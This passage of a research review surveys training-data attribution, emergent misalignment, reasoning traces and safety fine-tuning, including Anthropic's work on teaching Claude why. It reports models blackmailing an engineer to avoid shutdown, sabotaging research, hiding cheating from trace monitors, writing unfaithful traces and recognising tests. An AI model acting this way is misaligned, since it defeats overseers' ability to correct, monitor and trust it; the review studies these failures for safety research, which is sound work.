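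OLMoTrace uses no gradients. It searches for phrases from a model's answer in the training data of Ai2's OLMo models, which comes to 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The search has five steps:

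1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the stretches with the least probable combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the whole conversation.

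All this takes about four and a half seconds, by far the fastest of these methods. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. The model might have written the same phrase without that document, and an idea it absorbed but put into other words leaves no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) gives an example from programming, where renaming variables breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Moral arguments are probably even easier to reword than code.

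### When the methods disagree

The choice of method matters because different methods can rank the same documents differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods use four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity scores from a separate model, and shared words. Methods that use different sources mostly produced different rankings. The correlation between gradient methods and similarity scores from a separate model was negligible.

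Plain gradient comparisons and the version with the Hessian correction also gave very different overall rankings, so something like the reversal in the two-parameter example happens in real models. Still, a simple predictor could often use one method's scores to identify which of two documents the other method ranked higher. Several methods grouped examples of safety refusals with examples about a model's knowledge cutoff date. A researcher looking for the source of a refusal could easily mistake this odd match for a discovery about values.

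Testing which rankings are right requires changing the data and training again, which Schoenegger and Roth didn't do. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes such tests on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the bad behaviour, and training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model behave worse than training on the full set did.

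*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also reports that influence scores can pick out examples that raise or lower misalignment, but the top examples differed between models, and nobody could convincingly say what they had in common. Advice that was more wrong and more assertive tended to score higher, yet choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by score. Attribution can therefore find examples that affect misalignment without identifying a kind of text that a developer could commission or avoid.

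Whole documents may also be the wrong unit for measuring influence. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by a tenth at most. Removing half of all documents reduced it by a third but damaged the model's general language ability. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the team targeted clusters of tokens instead, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency.

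### Tracing moral explanations in OLMo 2

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, applied phrase matching to moral explanations. They gave language models dilemmas in six languages and asked them to reason step by step about whether an action was permissible. They could search the training data of only one model, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, and traced 26,382 of its English answers with OLMoTrace's method.

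More than 90 per cent of the matching documents came from a single web crawl. Pretraining supplied 96.4 per cent of the matches, midtraining 0.8 per cent and post-training 2.8 per cent. These shares need to be compared with the size of each stage. Liu and colleagues report that about 97.4 per cent of this model's training documents were in pretraining, 2.6 per cent in midtraining and 0.05 per cent in post-training. Pretraining documents therefore appeared among the matches about as often as their number would suggest, while post-training documents appeared about fifty times as often as their number would suggest.

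That doesn't show that post-training had fifty times the moral influence, because post-training data contains many step-by-step answers in an assistant's voice, and a new answer in that style will share phrases with them whatever its subject. Farid and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the larger share of later-stage matches in some other languages.

Only about 3.1 per cent of the tokens in the English answers belonged to matching phrases. The matches were mostly in the middle of the reasoning, seldom in the final decision, and were as common in wrong judgements as in right ones. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from varied sources rather than reciting moral judgements it has read. The low overlap is good evidence against recitation, but phrase matching can't show whether the model is applying a general principle or closely paraphrasing a few pages. The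 researchers also accept that a match doesn't show which document produced a judgement.

They also argue that similar moral reasoning can come from different training text. The main web crawl supplied 72 to 78 per cent of matches for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish answers but only 18 per cent for Russian ones, yet explanations were mainly utilitarian in every language except Hindi. This argument is weaker than the one about recitation because the researchers classified the ethical style of explanations by one model, Qwen 3.5, and traced the phrases of another, OLMo 2. They also traced few answers outside English, apart from a larger set in Chinese.

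### Searching the web for the origins of misalignment

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) combined attribution with an intervention to find out whether ordinary human writing could cause emergent misalignment. Language models had written all the fine-tuning datasets previously known to cause it.

One study fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and trained comparison models on sound advice from the same field. It then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many "features" that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme. Training on the harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to get a model to break its rules, and weakened features for refusal and empathy.

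To check that these features affect behaviour, the researchers turned some of them up. Turning up one feature in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, raised the share of misaligned answers to 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent at most after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Turning up randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

Vetter and colleagues then looked for web pages that activate the same features. Since the models' own pretraining data is secret, they used a stand-in of one million web documents from Ai2's Dolma 3 collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. The highest-ranking pages included accounts of villains, domination and coercion, along with mocking or cynical commentary. Many were blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters.

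For three of the features, they selected 1,000 of these documents and had a language model write a prompt that each could answer. GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the text with instructions to preserve its content and tone. In a parallel set, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The test consisted of eight open-ended questions with 30 answers to each, and GPT-4o-mini also graded every answer for alignment and coherence. Gemma 3 gave these results at the highest learning rate:

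| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice (5,400 examples) | 35.00% | 5.42% |
| Retrieved human-written texts (1,000) | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Synthetic question-answer pairs made from retrieved texts (1,000) | 10.42% | 9.58% |

The human-written texts didn't reliably cause misalignment in any of the three models tested. Part of the difference from the synthetic pairs may come from the scoring, since an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among Gemma 3's coherent answers, the misalignment rates would be about 6.7 per cent for the human-written texts and 11.5 per cent for the synthetic pairs, a smaller gap than among all answers.

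Subject matter did make a difference, as only 3.96 per cent of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned when GPT-4o-mini wrote the pairs from randomly chosen documents. Vetter and colleagues conclude that dark subject matter isn't enough on its own, and that the structure of the answers or the way language models phrase things also plays an important part. They can't tell which of these two matters. The experiment had no human-written answers in the ordinary question-and-answer style, which would have helped to separate them.

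Another possible explanation is that turning a fan page into a synthetic answer may change who is behaving badly as well as the format. The page describes what a villain does, but the answer may have the assistant itself talk like the villain. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning links the assistant role to a character the model already knows from pretraining.

The result also doesn't show that such pages are harmless in pretraining. The researchers tested them only in fine-tuning, on models that had already learned to act as assistants, because they lacked the resources to add or remove them during pretraining. They also used the same random seed throughout, so the variation between runs is unknown.

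### Confounds

The same few confounds recur in studies of data categories.

The effect of a text's quality can be mistaken for the effect of its subject. If careful essays about honesty replace average web pages and the model improves, the improvement may come more from the careful writing than from the subject. A fair comparison would replace the same pages with equally careful essays about another subject, such as bridge-building. Filtering both sets with a quality classifier isn't enough. Matlin and colleagues cite several studies in which such classifiers' ratings didn't match how useful the text was for training. In some long training runs, unfiltered text overtook filtered text once the filtered text ran out and had to be repeated.

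The effect of a text's format can be mistaken for the effect of its content, as the experiment on villains shows. To separate the two, a researcher needs to compare the same content in two formats and different content in the same format. Using a language model to rewrite the text requires particular care, because rewriting can change the tone, the speaker and the advice at once.

A third problem is that the test may resemble the training data. Suppose a model trains on stories in which an AI system declines to blackmail an executive, and the test gives it a chance to blackmail one. A good result might mean only that the model has learned how that story ends. The test should also include out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from the training examples, such as a chance to falsify a safety record. Similarity can also make attribution methods look better than they are. In *Concept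 Influence*, some methods that need less compute did especially well when the fine-tuning data and the test came from nearby domains.

Finally, a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. This is especially likely with training text about AI safety, which often describes the tests themselves. If a model trained on such text does better in tests, it may have become more honest, or it may have become better at recognising staged scenarios, such as an invented company with a secret planted in its emails. Researchers can look for mentions of testing in the model's reasoning traces, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. A better check is to make some scenarios much more realistic than others and see whether the benefit of the new data shrinks as realism increases.

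## Reasoning traces

A model must write down its thinking before researchers can search its reasoning traces for signs that it recognises it is being tested. In 2021, language models usually gave an answer without writing out their reasoning. MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project was an early attempt to change this by having people write out the thinking.

### Thoughts written by people

MIRI hypothesised that training on visible thoughts would make models easier to understand, and might also make them more capable as a side effect. The project used interactive stories, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" narrates what happens. Models could already tell such stories fairly well, and MIRI thought an introspective author could explain why one scene followed another.

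In a sample story, zombies are attacking a magical academy, and the player hears a shout and asks what it was. The dungeon master's thoughts come before the reply. The shout came from Morven, a fire mage. The player's roommate, Lior, recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombies, so he will worry about a fire. In the reply, Lior says he hopes Morven isn't about to burn the place down. Other thoughts are about how to tell the story, such as what the player needs to know by now, or record facts that later scenes mustn't contradict.

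MIRI wanted each story to run for about 1,000 steps, with roughly 250 words of thoughts for every 50 words of narration. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for a further hundred, which it expected to take 20 author-years. One part of the planned system would predict the next thought from the story so far, and another would predict the narration from the story and the thought. If this worked, a reader could use the thoughts to predict the story, and changing a thought would change what happened next. The same standard is useful for moral reasoning, where a trace governs an action only if a different trace would have led to a different action.

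MIRI later replaced the prizes with a payment of $10 per step, and then shut the project down. The closing date is 31 May 2024 in MIRI's announcement but 31 May 2023 in its guide for writers. The 2024 date is more likely because, according to the guide, MIRI stopped recruiting writers on 12 October 2023.

By then models could write the traces themselves. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code produces long traces without a paid author, and other models can then train on them, as Olmo 3 did. MIRI's hundred stories would have come to about 30 million words, or perhaps 40 million tokens. Olmo 3's midtraining mix alone contains about 200 times as many tokens of reasoning traces. But this kind of reinforcement learning selects traces for reaching answers that a program can check, not for showing how a thoughtful person makes a difficult decision or for being easy to follow.

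Some researchers still collect people's thoughts. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired 2,155 real chatbot conversations with 10,174 notes in which users explained why they had sent a message or what they thought of the reply. Three leading models were poor at guessing these thoughts from the conversations, averaging 2.93 for the reasons and 2.54 for the reactions on a five-point scale of similarity. This supports the argument that text leaves out thinking that a capable model can't easily infer.

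Jin and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on replies rewritten to take account of users' thoughts. Its style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares models' answers to difficult requests, rose from 22.5 to 48.1 per cent. Rewrites based only on users' messages raised it to 43.6 per cent, so the thoughts added 4.5 points to a gain of 21.1. The researchers describe this as an improvement in alignment, but it is alignment with what users want from a reply. Knowing that a user found an answer too long, for example, can make the next answer more useful without making the model more honest.

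### Safety traces made from written policies

Safety traces start from rules, not from anybody's recorded thoughts. In deliberative alignment, a method from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, a model learns to reason over written safety policies before it answers. The original work used private data and an expensive combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built an open and much smaller version in six steps:

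1. They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories, including self-harm, privacy and misinformation. Each policy sets out an objective and rules for responding.
3. GPT-4o sorted the requests into categories. A request for help with a deceptive email to steal banking details went under privacy, for example.
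4. DeepSeek R1 received each request together with the relevant policy, and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer.
5. GPT-4o scored each result for safety, for applying only the relevant rules, and for sound reasoning that matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.
6. The team removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

The finished examples contain the request, the trace and the answer, but not the policy. A model that trains on them therefore has to learn to recall the rules for itself. (A developer could also train a model on the policies directly.)

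Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models that had already learned to write long traces from DeepSeek R1. On average, the share of safe responses rose by 40 percentage points across four tests, while the score on five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge fell by 1.1 points. Individual models varied, as results for three of the smaller ones show:

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
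|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |

Before this training, the three models scored lower for safety than their ordinary chat versions, which scored between 80.7 and 85.0. Learning to reason at length evidently doesn't make a model safe. The training took only 45 minutes on eight graphics processors for an 8-billion-parameter model.

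However, every training example starts from a harmful request, and the safety tests consist of harmful requests too. A model that had merely become quick to refuse would do well on those tests and lose little on mathematics, so these averages don't show that the models weigh requests more carefully. The eight categories cover misuse by people, but they don't include an AI system's own deception or pursuit of power, which Tice and colleagues found missing from other safety data.

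### Adding reasoning data earlier

STAR-1 is a fine-tuning set. Akter and colleagues tested whether reasoning data helps more in pretraining by training four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch. One version had no reasoning data in pretraining, and the others had a large and varied set, a small set of long and careful traces, or both. They then trained each version with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, followed by reinforcement learning.

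The models with early reasoning data stayed ahead throughout and finished with a 19 per cent lead on expert-level tests. The model without it didn't catch up, even with more intensive fine-tuning. Variety in the data was most valuable during pretraining, while quality was most valuable during fine-tuning. Adding more fine-tuning data of mixed quality reduced mathematics scores by about 5 per cent.

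Akter and colleagues also found that adding the careful traces to the varied set made little difference straight after pretraining but gave a further 4 per cent gain after fine-tuning. A researcher who tested for values only at the end of pretraining could miss a similar delayed effect.

This is good evidence that early data can have lasting effects on ability. But the tests covered mathematics, science, code, general reasoning and instruction-following, and none measured values. Skill at long calculations may need more practice than fine-tuning can provide, while a model might learn a habit of candour from a few thousand examples. The varied set also ranged from simple questions and answers to long dialogues, so we can't credit all its benefits to traces. The case for putting moral deliberation in pretraining would require repeating the experiment with traces about moral decisions and testing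 what the models do.

### How much the traces themselves contribute

A training example with a trace also has an answer, and a model may learn more from the answer than from the trace. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues compared training with and without traces in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), as part of a study of inoculation prompting. In this technique, the developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour in the training data acceptable, in the hope that the model won't learn to be a bad character in general.

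The bad behaviour in this experiment was giving wrong answers to trivia questions, which the instruction told the model to do on purpose, as if playing a game. Inoculation can make a model behave well in ordinary tests but leave it misaligned when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The misalignment can extend beyond trivia to harmful advice or extreme views on unrelated subjects.

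Qwen3-32B wrote the wrong answers with its thinking switched on. DeepSeek-V3.1 then trained on 6,000 of these examples, either with the traces or with the traces removed. A comparison model trained on answers that Qwen had written without thinking. The researchers asked all the models open-ended questions that had nothing to do with trivia, with the training instruction in place:

| Training data for DeepSeek-V3.1 | Misaligned answers |
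|---|---|
| Answers written without thinking | 18.4% |
| Answers written after thinking, traces removed | 6.3% |
| Answers written after thinking, traces included | 3.1% |

Training on data without reasoning traces reduced misalignment by 12.1 points, about four fifths of the total 15.3-point drop. Including the traces halved the misalignment that remained.

Dubiński and colleagues think that a trace helps by giving an innocent reason for the bad behaviour, such as the user wanting an incorrect answer. That could explain the drop from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent, but not the larger drop, because the examples that produced it contained no reasons. The researchers note that those examples still had the markers that normally surround a trace, with nothing between them, and that this format may have had some effect.

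The answers themselves may also have differed, since a model that has thought about the game first might write wrong answers that sound more playful and less deceitful. In another experiment in the same study, conditional misalignment was higher when the model being trained assigned the training text a lower probability. If DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned a higher probability to the answers written after thinking, that could also have reduced conditional misalignment. Training on both sets of answers in exactly the same format would show how much the markers matter.

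The researchers switched thinking off during the test, so the models wrote no traces. Any benefit of training on reasons therefore carried over to answers that the model gave without reasoning. The effect was weaker when Qwen3-32B was the model being trained.

### Whether moral reasoning governs action

In the trivia experiment, the traces gave reasons for a simple act that the instruction had already determined. A moral trace is supposed to help a model decide what to do, but models may learn to write thoughtful-sounding traces without changing their decisions.

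In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas, including whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that could save his wife. Language models sorted more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, compared with about 20 per cent of people's. Asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

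The models' reasons mostly matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave higher-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues placed at a lower stage. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1.

The 86 per cent figure suggests that a high-minded explanation reveals little about a particular model, since nearly all models produce one. The evidence of a mismatch is weaker, because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons. Someone at any stage might decide for or against stealing the drug, so it is doubtful that a choice has a stage of its own.

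Giving advice is more ordinary than solving a classic dilemma. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) wrote 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance. In each situation, a model first stated which of ten basic values, such as security and self-direction, its advice should encourage. It then gave advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. A classifier identified which values the advice actually encouraged.

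Reasoning lowered the agreement between stated values and advice in three of the four models. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and random labels score about 0.30, GPT-4o fell from 0.453 to 0.415, Llama 3.1 8B from 0.477 to 0.432, and Qwen3-8B from 0.442 to 0.399. Gemini-3-Flash rose from 0.477 to 0.498.

These changes are small, and a fall doesn't necessarily mean that a model has failed. The models stated their values before working through the problem, and working through a problem can reveal good reasons to depart from a first impression. A considerate adviser might also think about the user's ambition and decide not to mention it.

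Rakshit and colleagues also found that rewriting the models' final advice improved agreement more than correcting the reasoning and generating new advice from it. By MIRI's standard, this counts against the reasoning, because changing it changed the advice less than expected. But the system that rewrote the advice used the same kind of classifier that scored it, which gave direct rewriting an advantage.

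Both studies tested finished models, and most of the models Rakshit and colleagues used reasoned only because they were prompted to. The results are a reason to distrust moral reasoning as evidence of moral conduct, but they don't show whether training on better traces would make a model's conduct match its reasoning more closely.

### Rewarding moral reasoning

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for its moral reasoning as well as for its choices. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) began with 680 dilemmas on which people disagree. For each dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one utilitarian reasoning trace, one based on duties and one based on virtues. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the format from some of these traces. Reinforcement learning on 119 dilemmas then trained separate copies of the model, each towards one moral framework.

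A copy gained 3 points for the action its framework favoured, lost 1 for the other action and lost 3 for an unclear decision. It also gained 0.3 for each of the framework's keywords in its reasoning, up to a limit of 2. An and Du set this limit so that a copy couldn't benefit from using the right vocabulary and choosing the wrong action.

They tested the copies on 50 new dilemmas with a prompt that didn't mention any framework. In one, a terminally ill mother asks for help ending her life. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the duty-based score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue score started at 0.586 and training didn't improve it.

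An and Du calculate the score of 0.964 by converting the rates for the three frameworks into shares that add up to 1, so it doesn't mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96.4 per cent of the time. Their formula can magnify small differences. They also report the best score from any point in training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas, which inflates the result. All of these dilemmas offer two options and come from the same dataset as the training examples, although An and Du call them out-of-distribution.

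The experiment suggests that a small model can pick up a moral outlook from about a hundred dilemmas and apply it to similar ones. It doesn't show that rewarding the reasoning helped, because no copy of the model was trained on the reward for choices alone. Choosing correctly also earned 4 points more than choosing wrongly, while keywords earned 2 at most.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) used a stronger control. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the moral reasoning behind Gemma's moves from 0 to 4, and the score formed part of the reward. In a quarter of the games, an added instruction gave the model a persona that pushed it to abandon its ethics. A control model met the same kinds of persona but received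 a random score between 0 and 4.

The test used 205 short scenarios, each with four possible actions that had ratings for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The ratings ran from 0 to 1, with lower ratings for more ethical actions. Singh measured how much a model's choices worsened when it was given a persona:

| Training | Average worsening |
|---|---|
| None | 0.175 |
| Random reward, with personas | 0.168 |
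| Moral reward for actions, with personas | 0.045 |
| Moral reward for reasoning, with personas | 0.030 |

The random-reward result shows that meeting hostile personas in training wasn't enough to make the model resist them, but the reward may not have needed to be about morality. A judge that scored reasoning only for consistency might also have taught the model to keep its own judgement under pressure. Singh acknowledges that the study lacks such a control and that nobody checked the judge's scores against human moral judgements.

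The result for the model given a moral reward for its actions adds to the doubt. Gemma already cooperated so often that this reward applied in only 10 of 3,040 attempts, yet the model became nearly as resistant as the one rewarded for its reasoning. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still have a useful effect on a model, but accepts that some other property of sparse rewards could be responsible.

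The model became harder to talk out of its judgements, but those judgements also agreed less often with people's. Its accuracy on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgements, fell by about 11 points from 78 per cent. Personas based on named fictional characters still had some effect. When a much smaller model trained on similar rewards, the judge gave almost every attempt the same score, which Singh thinks taught that model to sound ethical without acting any better.

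### Hidden traits in another model's traces

Most reasoning traces in training data come from another model, and they may pass on more than that model's reasoning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats as well, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. If a preference can pass through numbers, checking every trace for bad content might not be enough to keep a bad trait out of the student.

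Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular fine-tuning method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, saves memory by leaving a model's original parameters W₀ unchanged and learning a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin tables of numbers. The rank r sets how many independent directions the correction can use, and α sets its size. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at very low or very high ranks, and absent when the researchers adjusted all the model's parameters.

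The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen model was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that called the model being trained ChatGPT. It later mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when given the same instruction, but in 0.9 per cent when the instruction called it Qwen.

This is more reassuring for laboratories that adjust all of a model's parameters than for the many developers who use LoRA because it takes less compute. Nief and colleagues also couldn't test OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the original effect appeared reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service works. They studied only numbers and harmless preferences, so their results don't show what happens with long traces about moral choices.

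A student model can also pick up values without a hidden channel, by imitating opinions that the traces state in plain words. A filter like the Olmo team's, which looked for Chinese political values, catches only the values someone thought to look for.

### The cost to monitoring

Reasoning traces let people and programs check what a model is planning, but training can make them less reliable for this. If a model's reward falls whenever its trace mentions cheating, it can get a higher reward either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Singh cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which this kind of penalty taught a model to hide its cheating. Methods that reward moral reasoning, including Singh's own, carry the same risk.

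Supervised fine-tuning on safety traces seems safer because the model imitates examples and isn't penalized for admitting to something it has done, but it might still prevent a monitor from spotting bad intentions. Every trace in STAR-1 had full marks for safety and sound reasoning, and a model trained on such traces might learn to begin by citing the right policy whatever it does next.

Traces can be misleading even without this kind of training. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Kasat and colleagues, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote traces that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers. Further training on polished traces could make models' traces even less reliable as evidence of their reasoning.

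One precaution is to keep traces out of the grading. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic did this in reinforcement learning experiments that MacDiarmid and colleagues published in 2025. The models wrote their reasoning before answering, and the developers removed it before grading the response, so a model couldn't lose reward for what it admitted in its trace.

This protection is incomplete because the models were trained on the traces too. If the response gets a high score, training can still make traces more common in which the model argues for a bad shortcut or doesn't mention it.

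A developer who wants to use traces to teach values could include them in supervised fine-tuning and then leave them ungraded in reinforcement learning. This would avoid the direct pressure that led to concealment in the work by Baker and colleagues. To check whether the traces were still useful for monitoring, the developer could give the model opportunities to misbehave and compare its actions with the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

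## Conversations about values and ethical dilemmas

An assistant can explain its reasons in its replies as well as in a reasoning trace. For example, it might tell a worried engineer what to consider before overriding a safety rule. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether training on such explanations changes what a model does when it has tools and a job to finish. The training conversations contained no internal reasoning traces, so "reasoning" here means what the assistant tells the user.

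### Refusals with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic published simulated workplace tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option an average of 22 per cent of the time across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had finished pretraining this model before publishing the blackmail test, so the pretraining data could not have included accounts of it.

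The researchers first trained the model on scenarios similar to those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an assistant that assesses damaged boats faces a trial against a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. A language model then removed the transcripts in which the assistant chose the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, lowered the rate only to 15 per cent, even though the assistant made the right decision in every one.

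The researchers then generated new responses by giving the assistant an extra instruction, which they deleted before training. The most effective instruction was to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation at more length, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. With about 85 million tokens of this data, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.

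Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. The comparison comes close to testing the argument that explanations help a model settle on the intended values, because no assistant in either set misbehaved. But the responses differed in more than their reasons. In the published excerpts, the assistant with the extra instruction plans to document the problem, object to the unfair criteria and go through proper channels. The assistant without it declines to sabotage its rival and mostly discusses its own goals. The better data may therefore have also taught the model what to do instead in such situations. A cleaner test would keep all of the assistant's actions the same and vary only the explanation.

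### Advice to people who face a dilemma

To get further from the test, Kutasov and colleagues built a second dataset in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant has no tools and no stake in the outcome. Claude produced the conversations in six steps:

1. It divides Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, into sections that different prompts can address.
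2. It invents situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and fairly high stakes, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated material.
3. It drafts the prompt.
4. It reviews the draft and improves it. The guidance for this step notes, for example, that real people seldom introduce themselves by name or lay out their problem in tidy paragraphs.
5. It writes a first response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
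6. It rereads the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

In a published example, a security architect for a regional power grid explains that staff must approve any defensive action affecting more than 10 per cent of network capacity. The rule was introduced after an automated response accidentally cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the delay, and the architect asks how far to raise the threshold. The assistant declines to name a number because the decision belongs to the operations teams, the executives and perhaps the regulators. It suggests letting automated systems take small, reversible steps immediately while keeping human approval for drastic ones, and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

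Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like data:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|
| No added data | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, bad actions filtered out (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning (about 85 million) | about 1% |
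| Advice to users (3 million) | about 1%, or zero |
| Advice without step 4, improving the prompt | 2% |
| Advice without step 6, rewriting the response | 19% |

The fifth row has two figures because the post is inconsistent. Its introduction gives the rate after advice training as zero, but its ablations (repeat experiments with one step left out) imply about 1 per cent, since Kutasov and colleagues credit step 6 with a 19-fold reduction from 19 per cent. At 1 per cent, the model would still sometimes have taken the harmful option.

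Training on advice written for users also changed how the model reasoned about its own choices in the blackmail test. Before training, a model that chose blackmail might call it "an ethical gray area" and go ahead because its assigned goal was to serve American interests. After training, a model listed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and concluded that an AI system willing to blackmail people to avoid shutdown should be shut down.

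### The category or the rewriting

The ablations suggest that training on advice about dilemmas has little effect unless the responses are good. Conversations with the same subject and format but without the final rewrite left the rate at 19 per cent, only three points below the untrained model. Better responses also accounted for most of the effect of the test-like data.

The category still seems to matter once the responses are good, because the advice data needed only about 1/28 as many tokens. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many kinds of misconduct, ahead of the models trained on the small and large test-like sets.

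Calling step 6 an improvement in quality can be misleading, however, because the rewriter sees part of the constitution and can add values as well as clearer thinking. It might, for example, add a point about leaving a consequential decision to people, which the blackmail test rewards. To separate the two effects, a researcher could have Claude rewrite the same advice for insight and clarity without showing it the constitution, or rewrite it to fit a different code of ethics. If the version written without the constitution worked nearly as well, the benefit would come mainly from careful moral thinking; otherwise, it would come mainly from the constitution's particular principles.

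The advice data is also closer to the test than its format suggests. The pipeline starts by telling Claude that the problem is a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking which principles in the constitution are relevant. The power-grid example and the test are both about human control over automated systems. The model did have to generalise from advising someone to acting for itself, but the training data had already covered the theme.

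Changing a conversation's format can also help. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning on harmful requests, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools that the assistant never needed and varied the opening instructions more, but kept the users' requests the same. Scores on the three scenarios improved faster. They call the effect "small but significant" in their results and substantial in their introduction. Safety training may transfer better to tasks that involve tools if its conversations look a little more like those tasks.

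### What a perfect score leaves open

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary of this work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs. Advice data can't explain all of this improvement, because Anthropic also changed its documents, stories and reinforcement learning over this period, and it trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 directly on scenarios similar to the test.

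In tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, Haiku 4.5 also wrote in many runs that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic expected that the model had recognised them in other runs without saying so, and therefore didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in real cases. The company declined to give full results in the system card, the report it publishes with a new model, which the developer Simon Willison quotes.

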